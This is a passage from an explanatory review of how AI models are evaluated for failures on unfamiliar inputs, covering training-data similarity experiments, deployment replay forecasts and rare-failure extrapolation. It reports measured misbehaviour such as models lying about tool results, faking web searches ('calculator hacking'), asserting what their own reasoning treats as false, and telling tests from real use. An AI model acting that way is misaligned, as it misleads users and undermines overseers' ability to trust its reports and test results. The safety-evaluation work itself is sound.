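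Developers also train a model in stages. After the web text come examples of instructions with good answers, then data about which answers people prefer or which requests to refuse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define familiarity separately for each stage k. An input x is out of distribution for stage k if, for example,

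p_k(x) < τ_k

where p_k is the distribution of that stage's data and τ_k is a threshold. A coding request in an odd format may be familiar from the web but unlike any instruction example. If the model fails, it probably knows the programming language and has misread the request, so better instruction examples would help more than additional web text.

Developers can check resemblance to the later data more easily, because those sets are much smaller. Outsiders often can't, since companies seldom publish them. Wang and colleagues count an input as out of distribution for the model if it is out of distribution for any stage that is "operationally relevant to the task", but they don't explain how to decide which stages are. Their definition also identifies only a possible cause of failure, not a failure rate, since a prompt that resembles the safety examples might still get a bad answer.

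### Whether the notion still has a use

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) takes the most sceptical position. It calls the assumption of independent, identically distributed data "broken beyond repair" for evaluating generative AI, for three reasons. A test of generalisation should use examples unlike the training data. A model's earlier answers affect what comes next in a conversation. The space of possible strings is so large that testing whether two distributions are equal is "arguably vacuous".

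The space of possible prompts is so vast that two samples of long prompts from the same users would share almost no strings, so counting exact matches can't show that the samples have the same source. But developers can compare the samples by language, length, subject or number of typing errors. Engineers already compare photographs by brightness or weather, though the space of small photographs is vast too.

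Wanting test examples that differ from the training data is a reason to drop the assumption about training data, but not the assumption that test data resembles the data a model sees in use. If most prompts in use are new, new test questions resemble them more closely than questions taken from the training text do.

Successive messages in a conversation depend on each other, as video frames of one stop sign do, and testers can deal with this by counting each conversation as one sample. Replacing the model causes a harder problem, because users will reply to different answers and their conversations will change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this feedback as a new feature of deploying foundation models, and compares robustness to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed classifier.

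*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) makes a more limited complaint. It asks what should count as out-of-distribution data for a generative model, and adds that without access to the training data, it is unclear whether a given test set qualifies. Publishing the training data would solve the access problem, but someone would still have to choose among the seven rules.

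Wang and colleagues keep the notion of "in distribution" relative, because the right response depends on the kind of mismatch. A question about yesterday's news calls for a search, a twenty-digit multiplication calls for a calculator, and a case that nobody prepared for may call for a human. They answer the objection that larger models will make the problem disappear by arguing that no amount of earlier text contains facts from after training. This is convincing for news, but a system can recognise a question about yesterday from its date, without estimating any distribution. In less obvious cases the system has to diagnose the mismatch, and they list reliable diagnosis among the open research problems.

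The relative form works best when someone has fixed a reference data set. Suresh and colleagues knew that typing errors were new to their small model, and Ganguly and colleagues could measure distance from 40,000 chosen prompts. In both cases "in distribution" means "like this data set", and the argument is clearer if the developers name the data set.

### What a test can still support

A claim about the failure rate doesn't need any of the seven rules. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions in the Social World*, go further and recommend dropping the idea of a true distribution behind social data. They show that classical learning theory stays almost unchanged if one works with concrete populations instead.

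Suppose users ask a medical assistant ten million questions in a month. The developers sample 4,601 of these exchanges at random, and doctors find no dangerous answers. This supports a failure rate of at most 0.2%, as in the example of 4,601 stop signs with no misses. The calculation relies on the developers' random sampling and does not use the training data.

When developers test a model before release, the test questions must be unseen. This only requires that those particular questions were not in the training data, which is a much weaker condition than the two distributions matching.

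The remaining assumption is that next month's questions will resemble this month's, but the system itself can cause them to change. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a network congestion forecast that becomes wrong once operators use it to reroute traffic. Similarly, users who come to trust the medical assistant may start to ask about more serious illnesses.

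Researchers can measure a mismatch between test and use without knowing what is in the training text. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Suresh and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini scored 82.1% on clean questions and 74.9% when 5% of the words had typos. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a newer model that reasons before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. If a quarter of users' questions had this many typos, GPT-4o mini's accuracy in use would be about 80.3%. The web is full of typos, so these questions are in distribution by the support rule, but a test on clean questions still overstates accuracy in use.

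Losing the training half matters for rare prompts because a rare kind of question, like the faded stop sign in the village, may not appear in a random sample at all. For the stop-sign component, developers can point to training images of similar signs as a reason to expect a correct answer in an untested case. For a language model, they would have to show that the training text covers the rare question in a way that makes a correct answer likely, and none of the seven rules establishes that.

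## Experiments on similarity to web-scale training data

Even without an agreed definition of "in distribution", researchers can measure whether a model does worse on inputs unlike its training data. They can remove some data and retrain the model, count how often the words of a question occur in the data, or construct inputs that the data cannot contain. Retraining gives the clearest evidence because only the data change, but it is expensive, so researchers have mostly done it with models much smaller than commercial ones.

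### Removing sketches from the training images

OpenAI trained its CLIP model on 400 million captioned images to match images with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the best match among captions such as "a photo of a dog". It did far better than ImageNet-trained classifiers on several test sets that researchers regarded as out of distribution, such as ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects as ImageNet's photographs. One possible reason was that CLIP's training images included many drawings.

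Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images. The models correctly classified 35% of the test sketches that had no similar image in the collection, and up to 69% of those with a near copy. But unusual sketches may also be harder to recognise, so this difference doesn't prove that similarity matters. They therefore removed images and retrained:

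1. They started from about 200 million web images, from which they had already removed duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They removed every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that one.
4. They trained CLIP on the remaining images.

This removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A classifier trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images could not fully explain CLIP's performance.

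This procedure removes sketches of dogs that look like the dog sketch in the test, but leaves most sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural (mostly photographs), as renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or as ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. With a strict threshold, this gave them 57 million natural images. They trained CLIP on these and on other sets of the same size, and cleaned the test sets in the same way:

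| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when it was trained without them. The first set also lacks ambiguous images, such as photographs with drawings in them, but this does not seem to explain the loss. The third set lacks them too, and CLIP did as well when trained on it as when trained on random web images. The relative loss was about the same at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger collections, but they did not test any.

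They also checked the data from the 2023 experiment. Renditions made up at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning for all the test sets (about 12 million renditions), compared with at least 7.9% before pruning.

The 2023 result shows that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having seen a near copy of it, but the 2024 result shows that it recognises sketches much less well if it has seen hardly any. The first result therefore supports the claim that a web-scale model generalises to new examples of a familiar kind, while the second is evidence against extending that claim to new kinds.

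Neither experiment settles whether a model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats can recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP on smaller sets of captioned images to find out. The photographs always included all the objects, and the test always used sketches of the same group of objects:

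| Training data besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects | 19.2% |
| Other styles, such as paintings and clip art, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other objects | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches including the tested objects | 44.3% |

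Adding sketches of other objects did not help, and it slightly reduced accuracy when other styles were present. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned, as a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the objects it has seen in sketches. This fits the fifth row, where accuracy rose with sketches of objects that were not possible answers.

The training data in the second row contain every object and the sketch style, but not the tested combinations of object and style. Kempf and colleagues found that even a model trained on a varied mixture of styles scored 14 to 16 points below one trained on sketches of the tested objects. None of the mixtures produced a model that generalised well to very simple line drawings from the Quickdraw collection.

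### How often words and numbers occur in the training text

For language models, researchers can count how often the parts of a question occur in the training text, provided that it is public. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for three open models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. The models answered questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", and Razeghi and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the first number occurs in the Pile. They define the performance gap as

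Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

The largest model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), answered 36% of the multiplications correctly after two worked examples in the prompt, with a gap of 78 percentage points. For addition, its accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

Part of the gap may arise because small and round numbers, which are common in text, are also easy to multiply. The model did more than 20 points better on multiplications with 24 than with 23. The two numbers are nearly the same size, but 23 is prime, which may make it harder to multiply by.

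In a controlled experiment, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted two artificial tasks into an open training corpus at chosen frequencies. One task was a kind of comparison, and the other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 examples, half for training and half for testing. Larger models learned the rare tasks, but smaller ones did not. The test examples were new to all the models, so the larger ones had not simply memorised the answers.

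This suggests that larger models need fewer examples of a task, which would explain why newer models handle many rare requests well. It also means a developer who switches to a smaller, cheaper model can't assume it will still perform rare tasks, even if both models were trained on the same text.

Word frequency still affects accuracy in some recent tests. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models recognise grammatical sentences when rare words replace common ones. For some of the hardest-hit constructions, the accuracy of six models on yes-or-no questions fell by 12 to 18 percentage points between common and very rare words, for example from 90.5% to 72.6%. But on one of these constructions, models were slightly more accurate with rare words when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences instead of asking a question. The paper warns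 that the drops may not be purely a loss of grammatical knowledge, because a rare verb may not fit a construction as well as a common one.

### Improbable answers and altered tasks

A question made of common words can still have an answer unlike anything in the training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. When reversing a list of words, it was 97% accurate for probable answers and 53% accurate for improbable ones.

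McCoy and colleagues also altered familiar tasks without making them harder:

| Familiar version | Altered version | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift letters by 13 places, the usual cipher on the internet | Shift letters by 12 places | In one example, it decoded the familiar version correctly but turned the altered one into an unrelated sentence |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | In one example, correct for the familiar version and wrong for the altered one |
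| Translate into the common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game | Translate into a rare form | 42% correct for the familiar version, 23% for the altered one |

In the 12-place example, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent, so a reader who can't decode the message has no reason to doubt it. A medical assistant could make a similar mistake by telling patients to take a weekly drug every day, as they do most drugs.

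McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in working through problems step by step. On the ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But it did about equally well on the familiar and altered versions of tasks until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the same letter, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order.

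This difference didn't show up in the scores on the easier tests because o1 solved nearly all of them. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the second kind. A developer could therefore use the length of a model's reasoning to find unfamiliar tasks that don't stand out in test scores.

These results are from 2024 or earlier, and newer models probably solve many of the same tasks. But recent models can still be sensitive to how a familiar task is presented. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could tell if contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. The model answered 83 of 154 questions correctly (54%) when the prompt included worked examples, and 143 (93%) when it had the same instructions without examples. Outsiders can't tell which prompt is more like GPT-5.4's training data,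 so this is not evidence about resemblance to that data. It does show that a failure rate measured with one prompt format may not hold for another.

### Inputs that are unfamiliar by construction

Another approach is to create inputs that cannot have appeared in a model's training data. Suresh and colleagues did this by adding typing errors to the text they gave their small model, which was trained on error-free stories. They added at most one error per word and kept each word's length the same. The model read text one character at a time, so the errors could not change how the text was split into tokens. Such a change might have caused a separate problem.

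This control is impossible for models trained on the web, where typing errors are common. On the MMLU exam questions, errors in 5% of the words reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. Raising the share from 5% to 75% reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another 6 points. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost accuracy even though most of its reasoning contained signs that it had detected the errors. An error can remove information as well as make a question unfamiliar, for example by turning one drug's name into another's, so these drops can't all be attributed to unfamiliarity.

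Suresh and colleagues also used their measure of unfamiliarity to choose additional training data. Among texts with errors, further training on the 30% with the highest scores improved the small model's predictions more than training on the 10% with the lowest scores. Developers could use such a measure to choose which prompts from real use to add to the training data.

For images, *OODBench* uses photographs from existing collections, including street scenes recorded by cars. It treats an object as unfamiliar if it is not part of the main subject of the image, or if it appears in an unusual form. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each image matches the name of an object in it. Each model marks the pair of image and name as unfamiliar if the score is low or if another object scores higher. People check samples of the result. The hard set contains the pairs that both models mark.

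To bound the overlap with training data, the paper counts how many of the unfamiliar pairs have a match in each open model's training data. If 49 of 50 models stay within the 5% limit, then with 95% confidence, at least 89% of all such models would. This calculation treats the models as independent, but many open models share training data, so these 50 provide less evidence than 50 independent models would.

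The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the image, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92% on the ordinary pairs and 65% on the hard ones, and Google's Gemini scored 91% and 64%. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its score on the hard pairs to 73%, but the same instruction reduced GPT-4o's score on the ordinary pairs to 78%.

It is unclear how much of these drops comes from unfamiliarity. The method selects objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 fail to match with their names, and a half-hidden bicycle in the background is hard to see however many bicycles the training data contain. For closed models, *OODBench* infers unfamiliarity from the drop in accuracy itself, so the drop can't also serve as evidence that unfamiliarity causes errors. The benchmark is still useful for finding likely failures, since it is dangerous for a car to miss more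 objects at the edge of the scene, whatever the reason.

### When the test resembles the training data too closely

Test contamination occurs when the training data contain the test questions or close copies of them. The test data then resemble the training data more than operational data do, so the measured error rate is usually lower than the error rate in operation. Contamination is hard to avoid with web-scale training data because researchers often publish their tests on the web.

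Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Even if CLIP classified these images with the 69% accuracy it reached on duplicated sketches, removing them from the test would lower its 49.4% score by only about 0.6 points.

The same kind of contamination can matter much more for a safety target. Suppose a medical assistant gives a dangerous answer to 0.3% of new questions but never to questions from its training text. If half of the test questions come from that text, the measured rate is 0.15%, which meets a target of 0.2%. In use, nearly all questions are new, so the rate is about 0.3%, which misses the target.

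Removing exact copies of training images from a test set is not enough to make it unfamiliar, because the remaining images can still share the training data's style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that in several test sets meant to contain only natural images or only renditions, at least 5% of the images were in the other style. The CLIP model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests and 17.8% after they removed the natural images. The original score therefore overstated the model's performance on unfamiliar material.

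Developers can reduce contamination by writing new questions after collecting the training data and keeping those questions private, but this does not make the test data representative of operational data.

### Uneven transfer of safety training

A model is trained on far more web text than examples of refusing harmful requests, so it may understand a harmful request in a language or format that its safety training did not include, but fail to refuse it. Familiarity with the web text makes this worse, because a model that did not understand the request could not give a harmful answer.

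Suresh and colleagues found that prompts that get around safety training have high unfamiliarity scores. They report that adjusting the relevant parts of the model's internal activity made Llama more resistant to such prompts without harming its general reasoning. But the scores measure unfamiliarity relative to chatbot conversations, so they do not show how much the prompts differed from the safety training data.

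A refusal rate measured in English is therefore weak evidence about refusal rates in other languages. Developers can check by having people translate the same test requests into each language the product supports and comparing the refusal rates. They can do the same for formats such as tables or code. Users who deliberately look for gaps are a further problem because they choose the languages and formats where refusals are least reliable.

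### What a safety argument could claim

Developers of a medical assistant could use these results to argue that a new question doesn't need a close match in the training text, as long as the text contains many questions of the same kind. The support for this is indirect, since the clearest evidence comes from images. They could not use the results to argue that the size of the training data makes up for a missing kind of question. The experiments by Kempf and colleagues also give reason for doubt when the data cover two features separately but not together, such as when they include questions about a rare drug and questions in Welsh, but none about that drug in Welsh.

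None of the studies gives a way to calculate a failure rate from similarity. CLIP misclassified more than half of the sketches even when its training data contained many sketches, so good coverage in the training data is not evidence of a failure rate as low as 0.2%. Developers can instead use similarity to decide where to test. For example, they could group users' questions by how often the drug names in them occur in the training text, or in an open web corpus if the training text is secret, and measure the failure rate for each group.

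This can reveal failures that are not visible in an overall rate. If the assistant gives dangerous answers to 2% of the questions in the rarest tenth and to none of the others, its overall rate is 0.2%, which meets the target. To show that the rate is at most 0.2% in every tenth, at the same confidence level as before, the developers need 4,601 questions in each tenth with no dangerous answers, or about 46,000 in total.

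The safety case should also record the model version and prompt format used to measure the rates. The GPT-5.4 and rare-task results are reasons to repeat the tests if the developers switch to a smaller model or add worked examples to the prompt, even when the users and their questions stay the same.

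## Testing a language model on samples of recorded use

For a model that people already use, developers can measure the failure rate on a random sample of production traffic, the recorded requests from real users. A new model has no production traffic before its release, but its developers often have traffic from the model it will replace, and they can test how the new model responds to the same requests.

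### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and delete the rest.
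2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write instructions for a grading model that recognises each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each occurs. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic from the new model and compare.

Suppose a user asked the old model for the price of a train ticket, received an answer, and then wrote "and for two adults and a child?" The new model receives the prefix, which includes the old model's first answer and ends with this question, and writes the next reply. The grading model then checks, for example, whether the reply falsely states that a search was run.

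Let r(X → Y) denote the share of replies with a certain misbehaviour when model X answers conversation prefixes from model Y, and let r(X) denote the share once X is in use. The forecast is that r(X) will be close to r(X → Y). This relies on the part of the resemblance assumption that concerns test data. The prefixes have to resemble the conversations that users will have with X, and the replay has to produce the replies that X would give in the real product. The calculation does not use the training data.

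Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, in the versions that reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

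The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the replay more realistic. The model was in use by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and measured rates across the 60 pairs of release and misbehaviour. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 is off by this factor.

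The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that ranks invented facts as common and extremist content as rare will get a high one. The rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for their forecasts. Assuming that GPT-5.4 misbehaves as often as GPT-5.2 did gives 0.87, and the median error is about 1.5 either way.

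The table shows some of these rates, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts as true that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
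| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that forecasts from their simulation would beat the assumption of an unchanged rate. They scored both with the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a forecast gives the observed count a lower probability. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. The test gave p = 0.66, so the data do not support the hypothesis. An earlier version gave p = 0.20, but it contained a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate that favoured the simulation.

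The average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours. Compared with the old rates, the simulation did best on lying about tools and worst on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, its average would have been better than the old rates' average. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it helps.

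A decision about release may only require knowing whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and hard prompts predicted this for harmful content across all three new releases. Hard prompts are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI already uses them for its safety reports. In the 13 cases where the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times.

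Three of the hard prompts' six errors were ties. No model produced extremist content in response to any of these prompts, so the scores couldn't show a change. Without the ties, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Part of the simulation's advantage is therefore that it still detects rare misbehaviour after a fixed set of prompts has stopped producing any.

Hard prompts also give no direct estimate of how often a model fails in use, because nobody knows how often users send such requests. Williams and colleagues had to fit a line relating earlier models' scores on hard prompts to their measured failure rates. GPT-5.4 never failed on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and from this the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The measured rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

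### Changed prompts and imperfect replay

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The simulation predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose. Chance can't explain the error, because about 200,000 replayed conversations should have contained around 70 cases at the measured rate, while the forecast corresponds to about three.

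To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after the release. This splits the ratio between the real rate and the forecast into two factors:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] · [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first factor compares real replies with replayed ones for the same period of use, so it measures how faithful the replay is. The second compares two replays that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures how much the users' conversations had changed. The two factors can cancel, so if the replay halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast is exactly right even though both premises are false.

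Imperfect replay was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the replay was imperfect mainly because the software that generated the replayed replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, a difference they have since fixed. Replay is still difficult when a reply depends on a web page or file that has changed since the original conversation.

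Developers can measure the replay error before a release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. This would reveal a general fault in the replay, but it could miss one that affects only behavior specific to the new model, such as a new way of using the browser.

Changes in prompts can matter more for a different product or over a longer interval. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one release and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from the whole period of the previous release, and now think that sampling only the most recent weeks would have been better.

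Replay is hardest for agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling tools hundreds of times. Letting an unreleased model edit real files or send real requests could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, in a test that used about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent.

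The tool simulator was given the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A second model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. Misbehaviour rates in replays of GPT-5.4 were also close to those in real sessions. This is more relevant evidence, because a continuation can look real and still lead to misbehaviour at the wrong rate.

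### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

A test result may not carry over to real use if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, a problem discussed in the next section. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed traffic. GPT-5.2 usually recognised the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real traffic for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

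A failing tool can also make a model reason that it is being tested. According to a reply under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which summarises the paper, this happens in both real and replayed conversations.

### A public substitute for production traffic

Outsiders can't repeat this test, because companies keep their users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in each of 100,000 of these conversations.

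Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent production traffic. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use WildChat to identify the misbehaviours likely to be most common, but its forecasts are too imprecise to show that a rate is below a limit unless the forecast rate is several times lower.

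Companies usually hide a model's reasoning from outside auditors, and this reasoning can show that a false answer is deceptive rather than mistaken. When the grading model could not read the reasoning, the average error on WildChat for the forms of deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also be less representative of other companies' traffic, because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations.

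### What the sample leaves out

OpenAI's sample doesn't represent all use of its models. It contains only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Williams and colleagues also excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, business accounts, employees, requests from other companies' software, coding sessions (apart from the separate study of employees) and conversations with attached files. People may well use Temporary Chats for the subjects they consider most sensitive, so the excluded conversations could differ in the ways that matter most for safety. A safety case based on such a sample has to limit its claim to the same kinds of conversation or include a separate test of the others.

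Each replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new model's answers. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but the result was preliminary and came from releases that followed each other closely. A new ability could change what people ask for. If a medical assistant learns to read X-rays, conversations recorded before then will contain few requests to do so, and replaying them will not show how often it misreads one.

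Comparing the forecast with real traffic after release can't detect the grading model's errors, because the same model grades both. If it misses half of all lies about tools in each, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

Even an accurate grading model can't find failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. The chance that a failure with probability p appears at least once in n independent conversations is

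1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has a 9.5% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30 million conversations. Yet a service that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

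The search for new kinds of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated audit finds every new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. For 700,000 conversations and at most ten new kinds, they calculate that the audit would probably catch any kind that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies. The evidence that the audit works comes from one case. Applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before the release.

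### Extrapolating to rare failures

A reply either contains a failure or it doesn't, so a sample without failures shows little about how close the model came to failing. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal ninety-nine times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to estimate risks too rare to appear in a test. It defines a request's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that the request produces the harmful behaviour. The value of p can be measured by sampling many replies, or calculated from the model's probabilities for one particular harmful text.

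Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the value that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect that the highest scores lie on a straight line when plotted against log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

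Suppose a test of 1,000 requests shows that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. On a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

| One request in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
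| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Extrapolation |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Extrapolation |

A developer who saw no harmful reply in the test would still learn that a million similar requests will probably include one that gets a harmful reply about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's 2024 Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety case, so the forecasts are more useful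 for warning of a risk than for showing that a rate is below a target.

The method still assumes that test requests resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when they don't. Their experiment guaranteed a match because one model wrote all the requests from the same instructions. But in real use, people who want a harmful answer change their requests when the first ones fail. The assumption also has to hold for the most dangerous one in a million requests, where developers have the least data to check it.

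*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for estimating how likely a single request is to elicit a harmful reply, using fewer samples than sampling the model directly. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and reweight the results to match the original model. The method doesn't show how often users send the request, which is also needed to calculate a failure rate in use.

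### Models that play the user

Developers of a new product have no recorded conversations to replay. Even where recordings exist, they don't contain users' responses to the tested model's new replies. To test whole conversations, developers often have another language model play the user. Such a test resembles real use only to the extent that the simulated users resemble real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles airline and retail customers. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

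The simulated customers were easier to serve. They gave all their details at once and rarely complained when the assistant made a mistake. Only 1% of the messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. Simulators trained specially to imitate users produced lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following the task instructions.

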